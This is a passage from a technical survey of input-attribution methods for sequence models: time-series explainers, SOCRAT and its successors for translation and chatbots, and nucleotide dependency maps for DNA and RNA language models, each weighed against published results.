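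Integrated gradients had the smallest effect in the table from Leung and colleagues, yet it nearly came first here. The way each test removes readings probably explains much of the reversal. When Leung and colleagues removed a reading, they also masked every later reading of the same feature. Removing an early reading therefore removed many others, which helped methods that pick early readings. Gradients tend to fade as they pass back through a recurrent network, much as the weights of old inputs do, so gradient methods pick recent readings. Leung and colleagues found that masking fewer readings changed the order of several methods, although WinIT stayed ahead in every version they tested.

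CPD has the opposite weakness. It leaves the later readings in place, so they may reveal the reading it removed, and a sudden zero in an otherwise smooth series can disturb the model. Still, the results give reason to doubt that WinIT finds the most influential readings in general. Jang and colleagues make a good case for using gradients when the user has full access to the model. If the model is a closed service, augmented occlusion is a cheap alternative worth running alongside WinIT.

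*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports a more basic check on three tiny models with known formulas. Each model forecasts from two readings, and the table shows the score for the earlier reading.

| What the model uses | Correct score | TimeSHAP | FIT | WinIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the later reading | Zero | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
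| Both readings | Above zero | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The later reading, plus a term that is zero on all real data | Zero | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The extra term in the last model measures how far the two readings depart from a fixed ratio. The ratio always holds in the data, so the term is zero there. TimeSHAP breaks the ratio when it replaces one reading with an average, which makes the term nonzero. Whether 0.11 is an error depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe the model's behavior on real data, where the earlier reading makes no difference, or its formula, in which changing that reading changes the output. The paper also argues that correlation between the readings should make TimeSHAP wrongly credit the earlier one in the first model, but its own test gave 0.00.

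The zeros for the model that uses both readings are harder to justify. FIT was not designed for delayed effects, but WinIT was, and it missed one in a model that is about as simple as possible. A zero from WinIT is therefore weak evidence that a reading did not matter, and it is safer to test the effect of changing the reading directly before ruling it out.

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) raises a different complaint. It found that FIT's scores jumped between five-minute steps while patients' readings changed smoothly. Such scores are hard for doctors to use, but they could still be faithful to the model, since its prediction can jump when a reading crosses a threshold.

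*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports that perturbation methods now dominate the explanation of time-series models and names off-distribution inputs as their critical flaw. Some newer methods train a separate network to produce the explanations. *TimeSAE* (2026), for example, trains a sparse autoencoder to break a series into a small number of components and rebuild the series from them. It then explains the black box's predictions through those components. Training such a network requires a collection of similar series, whereas TimeSHAP can explain a single sequence with little more than the average value of each feature.

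## Dependency graphs between input and output tokens

Most of the scores described so far explain one output at a time, such as a fraud score or the probability of one word. A translation is a sequence of outputs, and each word may depend on different words of the source. Explaining an eight-word translation of an eight-word sentence takes a grid of 64 numbers. Each number measures the dependency between one input token and one output token, meaning how much changing the first changes the probability of the second.

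*A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2017) introduced SOCRAT (structured-output causal rationalizer), which estimates the whole grid of dependencies between input and output tokens from a single set of queries. It is meant for models that have no attention or whose attention is hard to extract, and it needs only the text of the model's outputs. SOCRAT rewrites the input many times, collects the model's output for each version, estimates the dependencies from these pairs, and sorts the words into groups.

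### Rewriting the input

The rewrites come from a variational autoencoder, a network with two halves. The encoder turns a sentence into a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and a spread around that point. The decoder turns points back into sentences. During training, the decoder has to rebuild each sentence from a point picked at random from that spread, so neighbouring points come to represent similar sentences. An ordinary autoencoder would probably fail here, because a small move in its space can produce a very different sentence.

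To rewrite a sentence, SOCRAT encodes it, moves a random distance away and decodes the new point:

new point = μ + random noise scaled by α and σ

Here μ is the point that represents the original sentence, σ is the spread around it, and α controls how far the rewrites stray. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained their autoencoder on 10 million English sentences. Given "Students said they looked forward to his class", it produced "Students said they looked around to his class" and "Some students said they really went to his class". With a large α it produced "What having they: visit to his language?", which is probably unlike anything most translation models saw in training. With a small α, many rewrites repeat the original. The user has to find a value in between and train a new autoencoder for each language or type of data.

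### Estimating the dependencies

SOCRAT then fits a logistic regression for each token of the original output. The fit resembles LIME's, but it predicts whether the token appears again when the model receives a rewrite:

P(output token j appears) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_1j s_1 + … + θ_nj s_n)))

Here s_i is 1 if source token i appears in the rewrite and 0 otherwise, and the weight θ_ij is the dependency between source token i and output token j. The same rewrites work for every output token, so 100 queries are enough to estimate all the weights.

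Suppose the source has two words, with weights of 3 and −1 for some output word.

| Source words that survive | Weighted sum | Probability of the output word |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 0.88 |
| Only the second | −1 | 0.27 |
| Only the first | 3 | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |

The output word depends heavily on the first source word, while the second makes it slightly less likely.

The last row shows a weakness in the published formula, which has no constant term and so predicts 0.50 for every output word when no source word survives. A source word that survives in nearly every rewrite acts as the constant, so it can get a large positive weight for any common output word, such as a French article, whether or not the source word affects it.

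The regression is Bayesian, so it starts with an assumption about the weights and revises it using the data. In SOCRAT, the initial assumption is that every weight is close to the same positive number. The regression produces an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for each weight. The margin matters because a word that disappears in only three of 100 rewrites provides little evidence about its effect.

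SOCRAT checks only whether a word occurs somewhere in the new output. If a German translation switches from "sagten" to its near-synonym "meinten", SOCRAT records that "sagten" has disappeared. It also ignores word order in both the input and the output.

### Cutting the graph into groups

The dependencies form a bipartite graph that links source tokens to output tokens. Almost every pair has some link, so the full graph is hard to read. SOCRAT therefore divides the tokens into groups, each with both source and output tokens, so that the links between groups have as little total weight as possible.

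SOCRAT accounts for uncertainty in the link weights when it divides the graph. Suppose one division cuts links with a total weight of 1.0 ± 0.2, and another cuts 0.9 ± 0.6. An ordinary method would choose the second because 0.9 is smaller. SOCRAT compares the worst cases, 1.2 and 1.5, and chooses the first. Assuming the worst for every link at once would be too cautious, so a setting limits how many links SOCRAT treats this way. Optimization software solves the problem, and it never reached the two-minute limit that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set. SOCRAT then ranks the groups by the total weight of the links crossing their borders, lowest first.

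The groups are easier to read than the grid, but they omit some dependencies. Each token belongs to exactly one group, so a source word that affects two distant phrases can appear with only one of them. Negative dependencies also tend to disappear, because cutting a link with a weight of −1 reduces the total. In the two-word example, SOCRAT tends to put the second source word in another group, although that word lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.88. The grid is therefore a better place to look for words that suppress an output.

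### What Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested

They applied SOCRAT to seven black boxes, using the term loosely enough to include a person.

| Black box | Attention | Known right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation dictionary | None | 100 words aligned by hand |
| Human translator, English to German | None | None |
| Microsoft's Azure translator, English to German | Unknown | None |
| Neural translator, English to German | Yes | None |
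| Chatbot trained on film dialogue | Yes | None |
| Neural translator with a planted bias, English to French | Yes | The planted bias |
| Azure translator, English to French | Unknown | None |

Of the systems SOCRAT was tested on, only the dictionary and the human certainly lacked attention, and neither is a trained sequence model. The experiments therefore show that SOCRAT runs without attention weights, but they provide no direct evidence about neural networks that lack attention, such as plain LSTMs. Where a model had attention, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola displayed the weights next to SOCRAT's results "only for qualitative evaluation purposes" and did not measure how well the two agreed.

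Only the dictionary test was scored. The dictionary lists the sounds of about 130,000 English words, such as V AW1 AH0 L Z for "vowels", and SOCRAT was used to infer which letters produce which sounds. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola marked the correct links for 100 words and compared SOCRAT with a statistical alignment program. The version of SOCRAT that allows for uncertainty had an error rate about ten percentage points higher than an "oracle" version of the program trained on the whole dictionary. That is a good result for a method that uses only a small set of similar words. The test did not evaluate the autoencoder, because the changed inputs were real words within two letter edits of the original.

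In the translation test, each of the three translators received 100 rewrites of "Students said they looked forward to his class". Their translations differed, but SOCRAT mostly divided the sentence into the same two phrases and ranked the group with the subject first. The dependencies were strongest for the human, a native German speaker. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that the human's translations were more coherent, possibly because a person remembers the previous sentence and the two programs do not.

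The instructions may explain part of this difference. The human was told to translate word for word whenever a rewrite made too little sense to translate normally, and literal translation strengthens the links between words. The experiment is also flawed because the human could remember earlier translations, while the regression treats each translation as a separate observation.

For another sentence, SOCRAT's groups agreed overall with the neural translator's attention weights, although SOCRAT found weaker links for function words such as "to" and "for". SOCRAT also correctly linked the translation's unknown-word marker to "appeals".

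### A weak chatbot and biased translators

SOCRAT is more useful when an output looks right for the wrong reason. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained a deliberately mediocre chatbot on about 14 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. It replied "I don't know" to "What do you mean it doesn't matter?", as if it had understood the question. They ran SOCRAT with 50 rewrites of the question and found that little besides "What" and "you" affected the reply. The attention weights showed much the same. They concluded that the chatbot had probably memorized a link between question words and stock replies. They could have tested this directly by asking it several unrelated questions that begin with "What".

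The planted-bias experiment is the strongest of the language experiments because the cause was known in advance. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took about 6,000 French sentences that use the informal "tu" and added "However" to the start of their English versions. They mixed these with a million sentence pairs without "however" and trained a translation model on the result. The model used "tu" when it translated "However, you might think this is good". SOCRAT found a strong dependency of "tu" and the verb "peux" on "However", and none between a second "tu" and "you". When they removed "However" from the sentence, the model switched to the formal register.

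Deleting one word and looking at the output confirmed the dependency, but this was an easy case because the planted link had no exceptions in the training data. SOCRAT only identified the word to delete, which helps more in a long sentence where the relevant word isn't obvious.

The last experiment tested for biases that nobody had planted. English sentences such as "This dancer is charming" don't specify the person's gender, but a French translation has to. Azure's translator tended to use the masculine for doctors, professors and people described as smart or talented, and the feminine for dancers and people described as charming or compassionate. SOCRAT found strong dependencies of "danseuse" on "charming" and of "ce" (the masculine "this") on "doctor". In a plural sentence where French doesn't mark gender, the dependencies between distant words were much weaker.

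Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that French grammar does not explain the strength of either link. This is wrong for "ce", which has to agree with the masculine noun "médecin". The link from "charming" to "danseuse" is better evidence of bias, since an English adjective should not determine the gender of a noun. They didn't test this link by changing only the adjective.

### Critics and successors

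He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, criticized SOCRAT for producing scores that only resemble attention. They also found it complicated to implement, so they compared methods using attention scores instead. On Chinese–English translation, masking the words that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of translation quality, by around one point more than masking those that attention ranked highest. Little can be concluded about SOCRAT from this result, because the evidence that its scores resemble attention is a few examples that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared by eye. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's finding that attention often falls on a full stop is another reason to doubt that attention scores can substitute for SOCRAT's.

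Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, criticized the usual measure, alignment error rate. It compares an explanation with word matches made by people, so it cannot assess explanations of translated words that match nothing in the source. They instead took the words that each method ranked highest, trained a new model to predict the translation model's next word from those words alone, and measured how uncertain the new model remained. For a Transformer, when leave-one-out picked the words, the new model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 5.5 equally likely words. The figure was 10.7 for gradient size and 13.8 for attention. Li and colleagues cited SOCRAT but did not test it, so whether it does better than plain leave-one-out remains open.

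In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) objected to the amount of computation required by methods such as LIME and SOCRAT, which have to fit a new model for each region of inputs. Their method, greedy rationalization, looks for the smallest set of context words from which the model still predicts the same next word. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the word that most raises the probability of that prediction. In their example, the model should predict "bark" and the set already contains "dogs". Adding "loud" raises the probability of "bark" to 0.41, while adding "hungry" raises it only to 0.13, so the method adds "loud".

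SOCRAT can need fewer queries than greedy rationalization. Greedy rationalization takes 20 + 19 + 18 + 17 + 16 = 90 queries to choose five of 20 context words for one output word, while SOCRAT's 100 queries cover all the output words. Most of SOCRAT's computation goes into training the autoencoder. Greedy rationalization also requires extra training, because ordinary models behave strangely when most of the context is missing. GPT-2, given only "the" somewhere after the first position, predicted another "the". Vafa and colleagues fixed this by training the models further on texts with missing words, which a customer of a closed service usually can't do.

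They also devised a test with a known answer that would suit SOCRAT. They joined two unrelated German sentences and did the same with their English translations, so a word in one translation should depend on nothing in the other pair. The sets from greedy rationalization contained an average of 0.12 words from the wrong German sentence, compared with 0.40 to 6.25 for methods based on gradients or attention. However, 9% of the explanations from greedy rationalization included at least one such word, slightly more than the 6% for the method that uses the size of the gradient.

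The closest successor to SOCRAT is LERG, which Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, designed for chatbots. In translation, most output words correspond to some source word. In conversation, "Good" answers "How are you today?" without translating any part of it. LERG also fills a grid of input and output parts, but it deletes input words instead of rewriting the sentence, and it holds the response fixed. In the version based on Shapley values, the dependency is the average of

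log P(output token | input with the word, earlier output) − log P(output token | input without it, earlier output)

over many random deletions of the other words. Taking logarithms puts likely and unlikely output tokens on the same footing. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 both count as 0.69.

Tuan and colleagues tested LERG on two chatbots based on GPT models. In a test of plausibility, they showed people only the highest-scoring 20% of the words in a message and asked them to pick the right reply from four. People chose correctly 56.0% of the time with words selected by LERG, 53.7% with a variant of Shapley values, 46.4% with LIME and 36.2% with random words. Words selected by attention did slightly worse than random ones, at 34.8%.

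In tests on the models themselves, this version of LERG beat the Shapley variant by 12.8% with the top words removed and by 5.1% with only those words kept. But people had written the replies being explained, so the results concern how the input supports a good reply. To explain a chatbot's own reply, the user would have to hold that reply fixed instead. LERG also needs log-probabilities, whereas SOCRAT can work with text alone.

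### Are the dependencies causal?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe linked tokens as causally related, which is partly justified. The user chooses the rewrites, so if a translator without randomness or memory gives different outputs for two rewrites, the difference between the rewrites caused the change in output. It is harder to tell which word was responsible. Shickel and Rashidi seem to have been cautious about the causal claim, since their survey lists SOCRAT under perturbation methods even though the survey has a separate heading for causality.

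*Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) uses a stricter definition: the effect of selecting a token is the change in the outcome when the selection of all other tokens stays the same. SOCRAT rarely makes this comparison because its perturbations usually change several tokens at once. For example, the perturbed sentence "Some students said they really went to his class" drops "looked" and "forward" from the original and adds "Some", "really" and "went".

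When two words always disappear together, the regression can't separate their effects. In the two-word example, weights of 3 and −1 give a probability of 0.88 with both words and 0.50 with neither, and so do weights of 1 and 1. The choice between them depends on the starting assumption, which treats all words alike, so SOCRAT would estimate 1 and 1. If the true weights were 3 and −1, the second word would appear to support an output that it makes less likely. The margins of uncertainty should be wide in such a case, but a user who sees only the groups won't see them.

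Another problem is that the regression leaves out the words that a rewrite introduces. Suppose a translator renders "dancer" as "danseuse" unless the sentence contains "he", and "charming" has no effect. Suppose also that the autoencoder adds "he" to 80% of the rewrites that lose "charming", but to only 10% of those that keep it. "Danseuse" then appears in 90% of the translations with "charming" and 20% of those without it, so SOCRAT wrongly reports that "danseuse" depends strongly on "charming". The user could add the new words to the regression, but with 100 rewrites, most of those words would occur only once or twice.

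An input word can affect an output word directly or through earlier output words. A translator writes "cette" (the feminine "this") before "danseuse", so "charming" might affect only "cette", which then makes "danseuse" more likely. SOCRAT's graph cannot show this because it has no links between output words. Ferrando and Costa-jussà separated the influence of the source words from that of the translation so far by adding noise to each in turn while leaving the other unchanged, but this requires access to the embeddings. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) introduces CAGE, which adds links from each generated token to later ones and can use any attribution method to measure them. It then adds up the influence along every path from the prompt to an output token. If "charming" had an influence of 0.7 on "cette", and "cette" had one of 0.5 on "danseuse",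 that path would contribute 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

When a chatbot picks its words at random, a user may want to know whether a particular word would still have appeared if the prompt had been different, a question that *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) analyses. Suppose a chatbot writes "tu" with a probability of 0.6 when "However" is in the prompt and 0.4 when it is not. If "tu" appears with "However" in the prompt, the chance that it would also have appeared without "However" is anywhere from zero to two-thirds, depending on how the random draws in the two cases correspond. Someone who controls the random draws can replay them with a changed prompt. A user who only sends queries can measure how "However" changes the probabilities, but not how it affected a particular answer.

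### Changing each word independently

Replacing words independently would better support the causal claim. The user decides at random, separately for each word, whether to replace it, and draws the replacement from a fixed list. The other words are then the same on average whether or not a given word is present, and new words no longer coincide with the loss of particular old ones. The difference in how often an output word appears with and without the source word is a fair estimate of the source word's average effect.

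If the user makes 100 versions and replaces each word half of the time, the standard error of the difference is at most

√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10

A typical version changes half of the sentence, though, so the estimate describes the word's effect in sentences quite unlike the original. Replacing each word only 10% of the time keeps the versions closer to the original, but then only about ten versions replace each word, and the standard error of the estimate can reach 0.17.

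Changing words independently also gives credit to words that repeat each other's information, as ContextCite's random removals do. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) argues for a stricter rule, where a part of the context gets credit only for information that the rest does not supply. If "she" and "actress" both indicate that a translator should use the feminine, neither gets any credit under this rule.

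A few queries are enough to test a suspected dependency between one pair of words. To test whether "charming" affects "danseuse", the user can keep "dancer" and switch the adjective between "charming" and "talented", then do the same with "doctor". This takes four queries if the translator always gives the same output for the same input. Rauba and colleagues also change one word at a time, but they measure the effect on the whole answer. Recording which output words disappear after each change would turn the same answers into a grid of dependencies.

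But changing words independently can produce bad sentences. Replacing "looked" with "went" but keeping "forward" gives "Students said they went forward to his class", which has a different meaning. The user can treat "looked forward to" as one unit, but then learns only the effect of the whole phrase. The autoencoder, which was meant to avoid such sentences, does so by changing words together, but this also makes it hard to separate their effects with SOCRAT. DNA has no grammar of this kind, so replacing any letter with another still gives a possible sequence.

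## Dependency maps in DNA and RNA models

DNA has only four letters (A, C, G and T), so a user can try all three alternatives at every position. Biologists call this in silico mutagenesis. The user replaces one letter at a time, runs the model on each version and records how much the prediction changes. A sequence of 1,000 letters takes 3,001 runs, including one for the original.

The procedure suits convolutional networks and other attention-free models because it needs no mask token and keeps the sequence at its original length. The changed sequences are usually fairly ordinary inputs, since individuals of a species differ by single letters in many places. One exception is a model that groups letters into tokens of varying length, because a new letter can change how its neighbours are grouped.

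*ReFeaFi* (Umarov, Li and colleagues, 2021) applied in silico mutagenesis to a convolutional network that finds promoters and enhancers in human DNA. A promoter is the stretch where a cell starts copying a gene into RNA, and an enhancer boosts the copying, often from far away. The paper averaged the effect of each substitution over groups of similar sequences. In promoters, the network favoured an A where copying starts and a C just before it, which matches a known promoter element called the initiator.

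Replacing the entire TATA box, a short motif upstream of many genes, with random letters changed the network's score by 35%, and replacing the initiator changed it by 9%. Replacing either of two other elements, DPE and CCAT, had little effect. A laboratory study of human promoters had ranked the elements in the same order, which suggests that the network had learned real features of promoters. But measuring the effect of each element separately does not show which positions work together.

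### Measuring one letter's effect on another

A DNA language model predicts each letter from the letters around it, giving a probability for each of the four possible letters at every position. *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements* (Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to fill a grid of dependencies like the one SOCRAT estimates for machine translation. The method changes one letter at a time, so it doesn't need regression to separate the effects of different letters.

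To measure how position j depends on position i, they replace the letter at i and compare the odds of each letter at j before and after the change. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. The dependency is

e(i, j) = max | log₂( odds of letter k at j after the change / odds of letter k at j before it ) |

The maximum covers the three possible replacements at i and the four letters k at j, so each cell of the map is the largest of 12 numbers.

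Suppose the letter at i is T and the letter at j is A. Changing the T to C might alter the predictions at j as follows.

| Letter at j | Probability before | Probability after | Change in odds | Size of log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | Divided by 21 | 4.4 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.15 | Multiplied by 5.7 | 2.5 |
| G | 0.04 | 0.40 | Multiplied by 16 | 4.0 |
| T | 0.03 | 0.15 | Multiplied by 5.7 | 2.5 |

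The odds of A fall from 9 to 0.43, a factor of 21, and log₂ 21 is about 4.4. The cell's value is 4.4 unless one of the other two replacements at i produces a larger number.

Each run predicts all positions at once, so 3,001 runs fill all 999,000 cells for a sequence of 1,000 letters. This works because Tomaz da Silva and colleagues leave the letter at j in place. If they hid it, so that the model had to predict it from the other letters alone, they would need a separate run for each pair and replacement, or about 3 million runs.

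A cell in the map does not show the direction of the change, and a large value can come from a letter that stays improbable. If the probability of G rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the value is 3.3, although the model still almost rules G out. The 12 numbers behind an interesting cell are therefore worth checking. In a yeast transfer RNA (tRNA, a small folded molecule that cells use to build proteins), the T at position 1 pairs with the A at position 72. The largest of the 12 numbers for these positions measured how changing the T to A affected the odds of T at position 72. The model's predictions followed the rule that A pairs with T.

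Researchers had already made similar maps for proteins. The categorical Jacobian, which Zhidian Zhang and colleagues described in 2024, replaces each amino acid with every other and records the change in the model's raw scores at every position. Because there are 20 amino acids, each pair of positions has 400 numbers, which the method combines into one using all their squares instead of keeping only the largest. The resulting maps show which amino acids touch in the folded protein. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model had learned which short motifs evolve together, not the physics of folding.

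### Reading the patterns

Certain shapes recur in the DNA and RNA maps.

| Pattern | Usual cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dense block on the main diagonal | A motif that a protein binds | Binding sites in yeast promoters |
| Block away from the diagonal | Two motifs that work together | The two ends of a yeast intron |
| Line at right angles to the diagonal | Two stretches of RNA that pair | The arms of a tRNA |
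| Line parallel to the diagonal | A stretch that occurs twice | A repeat in a yeast promoter |

Paired stretches appear as a line at right angles to the map's main diagonal because they run in opposite directions, so position 1 pairs with 72, position 2 with 71, and so on.

Long runs of A or T do not form dense blocks in a dependency map, although the model predicts them as confidently as binding sites. If one A in such a run is changed, the model can still predict the rest of the run from the remaining As. Leave-one-out has the same weakness when words are redundant.

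However, the weakness helps in finding binding sites. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues gave each stretch of six letters a block score, the 25th percentile of its dependencies. They tested it on 6.5 million letters of yeast sequence, of which 92,117 belonged to binding sites for 68 proteins. The block score did about as well as a scan with the proteins' known binding preferences. This is impressive because those preferences came from laboratory data and had helped define the correct answers, while the language model was trained without binding data.

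In yeast, the average dependency also falls by about 78% for every tenfold increase in distance, so a value of 1 at ten letters would correspond to 0.22 at 100 letters and 0.05 at 1,000. A distant pair should therefore be compared with other pairs the same distance apart. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues did this for yeast introns and found that the two ends of an intron depended on each other more than other pairs at the same distance.

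### Tests against laboratory data

The 2025 paper applied the method to 14 models. On 172 yeast tRNAs, the dependencies identified the paired letters almost perfectly. Replacing letters worked better than hiding them with a mask token or using gradients, both for this task and for finding the ends of introns.

Masking probably did worse because the letter's partner was still visible, so the model could infer a hidden T from the A it pairs with. Input marginalization has the same problem with words that are predictable from context.

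Tomaz da Silva and colleagues define a substitution's variant influence score as the average of its dependencies over all target positions. For 8,635 variants in nine human promoters, this score correlated with measured changes in gene activity better than evolutionary conservation or the model's probability for the new letter did. It performed about as well as Borzoi, a leading model trained on gene-activity data.

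The score did less well on ClinVar, a database of variants that doctors and laboratories have classified as harmful or harmless. It beat the model's probability for the new letter but did not beat conservation. The comparison with conservation may be unfair, because the people who classify variants often use conservation as evidence.

For RNA structure, the team used RiNALMo, a language model trained on 36 million RNA sequences. They compared its dependency maps with RNAalifold, which detects letters that changed together in related sequences, and with a version of RiNALMo fine-tuned on known structures. The table gives the AUC for ranking real contacts above pairs that do not touch. Standard contacts are the usual pairings, such as A with U (the RNA version of T).

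| Contacts | RNAs tested | Dependency map | RNAalifold | Fine-tuned RiNALMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33 with expert alignments | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Standard | 67 without them | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Non-standard | 33 with expert alignments | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Non-standard | 67 without them | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The fine-tuned model is the better choice for standard contacts. The maps are more useful for non-standard contacts, which help determine the molecule's three-dimensional shape. The other two methods do poorly on these, partly because they were designed for standard pairs.

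The maps also detect pseudoknots, where letters in a loop pair with a stretch outside it. On 2,530 RNAs that contain them, the AUC was 0.92. Most high-scoring pairs may still not be pseudoknots, because the test had only 21,051 pseudoknot pairs and about 175 million pairs that do not touch. A cut-off that accepted 1% of the pairs that do not touch would produce more than 80 false pairs for every real one.

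The most convincing test involved structures that nobody had described. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues searched the maps of regions just before genes in the bacterium *E. coli* for signs of folding, then treated living cells with dimethyl sulfate, a chemical that modifies unpaired A and C letters. The results supported four new structures. An analysis of letters that had changed together in related genomes also supported them, but that check is less independent because language models learn from the same evolutionary patterns. Four successes don't show how often such predictions are right.

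### Models without attention, and what the maps got wrong

Most of these results come from Transformers. The paper's main DNA models, called SpeciesLM, have attention layers, as do RiNALMo and the Nucleotide Transformer family. Evo is closer to an attention-free model because its design, StripedHyena, consists mostly of Hyena layers with a few attention layers among them.

Some DNA language models have no attention. *Transformer models in genomics* describes two: HyenaDNA, which uses the Hyena design, and Caduceus, which adapts Mamba to DNA. *DART-Eval*, a benchmark for DNA language models, includes both. Dependency maps require only a model's letter probabilities, so they can be computed for these models too. However, the strong results for RiNALMo and SpeciesLM are not evidence that maps from HyenaDNA and Caduceus would be equally good.

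The maps also exposed faults in several models. Nucleotide Transformer models predict tokens of six letters, of which there are 4,096. To get the probabilities for one letter, Tomaz da Silva and colleagues kept only the four tokens that match the original sequence at the other five positions, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. If the four probabilities are 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, the letter probabilities become 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Letters within the same token depend on each other more than on their neighbours outside it, which produces square blocks along the diagonal that look like binding sites. One way to tell them apart is to add a letter to the start of the sequence, which moves the token boundaries. A block that comes from the tokens should then move relative to the DNA, while a real binding site should stay where it is.

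Evo has a different problem because it predicts from left to right. It cannot recognize a tRNA until it has processed several of its letters, so the start of the tRNA shows misleading dependencies. Changing a letter also cannot affect predictions for earlier letters, so half of the map is empty. Also running the model on the opposite DNA strand doubles the computation but fills the empty half, and keeping the larger of the two values for each pair reduces the misleading dependencies at the start. HyenaDNA also predicts from left to right, so its maps probably need the same treatment.

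The largest differences came from the training data. On 266 human tRNAs, models trained only on human DNA had learned almost nothing about the structure, whatever their design or size. Models trained on many species had learned at least part of it, even if their training data contained no human DNA. Adding more human genomes did not help on the promoter test, where a model trained on 3,202 of them still did worse than multispecies versions. A likely reason is that human genomes are nearly identical, so they contain few examples of two paired letters changing together.

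### ReFeaFi's pair map

Umarov and colleagues had made a different kind of pair map four years earlier. Their convolutional network does not predict letters. It outputs a score for the whole sequence, so they measured whether two positions affect that score jointly. Let D be the fall in the score when the user removes the original letter or letters. The map, which they describe in words, is then

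V(i, j) = D(i and j) − D(i) − D(j)

Suppose i and j belong to the same motif. Removing either letter alone ruins the motif and lowers the score by 0.35, and removing both lowers it by 0.40, so V is 0.40 − (0.35 + 0.35) = −0.30. If each letter can replace the other, removing one might change nothing while removing both lowers the score by 0.40, so V is +0.40. If the two effects add up, V is zero. V is the interaction formula from the "not bad" example with the sign reversed.

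| | Nucleotide dependency | ReFeaFi's pair map |
|---|---|---|
| Output measured | Letter probabilities at j | One score for the sequence |
| Positions changed | Only i | i, j and both together |
| Direction | e(i, j) and e(j, i) can differ | V(i, j) = V(j, i) |
| Sign | Never negative | Positive or negative |
| Runs for 1,000 letters | 3,001 | About 500,000 |

The two maps measure different things. If two letters each raise a promoter's score independently, V is zero, but one may still help a language model predict the other. The pair map suits a network that predicts a particular biological activity, whereas nucleotide dependencies require a model that predicts letters. ReFeaFi also provides direct evidence from a network without attention.

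In promoters, the pair map linked the starting point to the TATA box and several other elements, including DPE. Replacing DPE alone had barely changed the score, so the pair map may have revealed an effect that single changes missed. In enhancers, the interactions were spread more evenly. Umarov and colleagues also tested the binding sites of JUND and BATF, two proteins that earlier studies had linked. These sites interacted much more clearly with each other than a JUND site did with a random location (p = 3 × 10⁻¹¹).

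### What the model learned and what cells do

A dependency map shows how a model's prediction at one position in a sequence depends on the letter at another. If changing the letter at position i alters the prediction at position j, the map shows a dependency of j on i, whether or not the two letters are functionally related in a cell.

Tomaz da Silva and colleagues generated random DNA sequences and inserted two copies of a random stretch into each. The dependency maps showed a line linking the copies, although the sequences had no biological function and the model could not have memorized them. The model had learned that stretches of DNA often occur twice, and used one copy to predict the other. Such a line in a natural promoter may therefore mean only that the promoter contains a repeat.

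Reversed copies can produce the same kind of line as paired RNA, and longer copies have a stronger effect. Reversed copies of two to seven letters, the usual length of the paired stretches in tRNAs, produced much weaker dependencies in shuffled sequences than in real tRNAs. A strong short line is therefore better evidence of pairing than a strong long one, which a reversed repeat could explain.

A missing dependency can also mislead. A model trained on human DNA may not have learned how human tRNAs fold, so its map can lack dependencies between letters that pair in the folded molecule. Even a strong dependency in a good model shows only that certain letters occurred together in the training genomes. Often this is because evolution preserved something useful, but shared ancestry and uneven mutation rates can have the same effect, and the dependency scores do not correct for either.

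Laboratory experiments can settle whether an interaction suggested by a map is real. If two letters pair, changing either one should weaken the fold, and changing both to another matching pair should restore it. Umarov and colleagues tested 20 of their network's newly predicted regions in human cells, and all 20 were active. This result supports the network's predictions, but it doesn't test the interactions in its pair map. The paper proposes testing those with artificial promoters.

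### Sequences that evolution did not produce

Engineers often want to know how a mutation would affect DNA they have designed. Such sequences can be off-distribution even though every letter is valid. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (Jiang, Liu and Wang, 2025) tested 12 DNA language models on artificial genes that work in bacteria, yeast or human cells. Many of these genes combine parts from distant species, and some have promoters made of random letters.

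Each gene was disabled by moving one part to the wrong place, for example by putting the signal that ends copying before the protein-coding part. Bacterial genes had 19 such changes and the other genes had 11. A model passed on a change if it gave the broken versions a significantly lower average probability than the working ones. With about 1,500 genes in each of five datasets, even a small average drop could count as a pass. Nine of the 12 models still failed on more than half of the changes in at least one dataset.

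The results depended heavily on the probability the model assigned to the working gene. On bacterial genes with random promoters, a large Nucleotide Transformer model failed almost completely when the gene's log-likelihood was below −27, but succeeded more than 80% of the time above −22. Nearly all of the 12 models tested showed this pattern. They included Caduceus and another model based on Mamba, so removing attention does not solve the problem. Most models also did worse when a change disrupted more steps of gene expression, although such changes should be easier to recognize as harmful.

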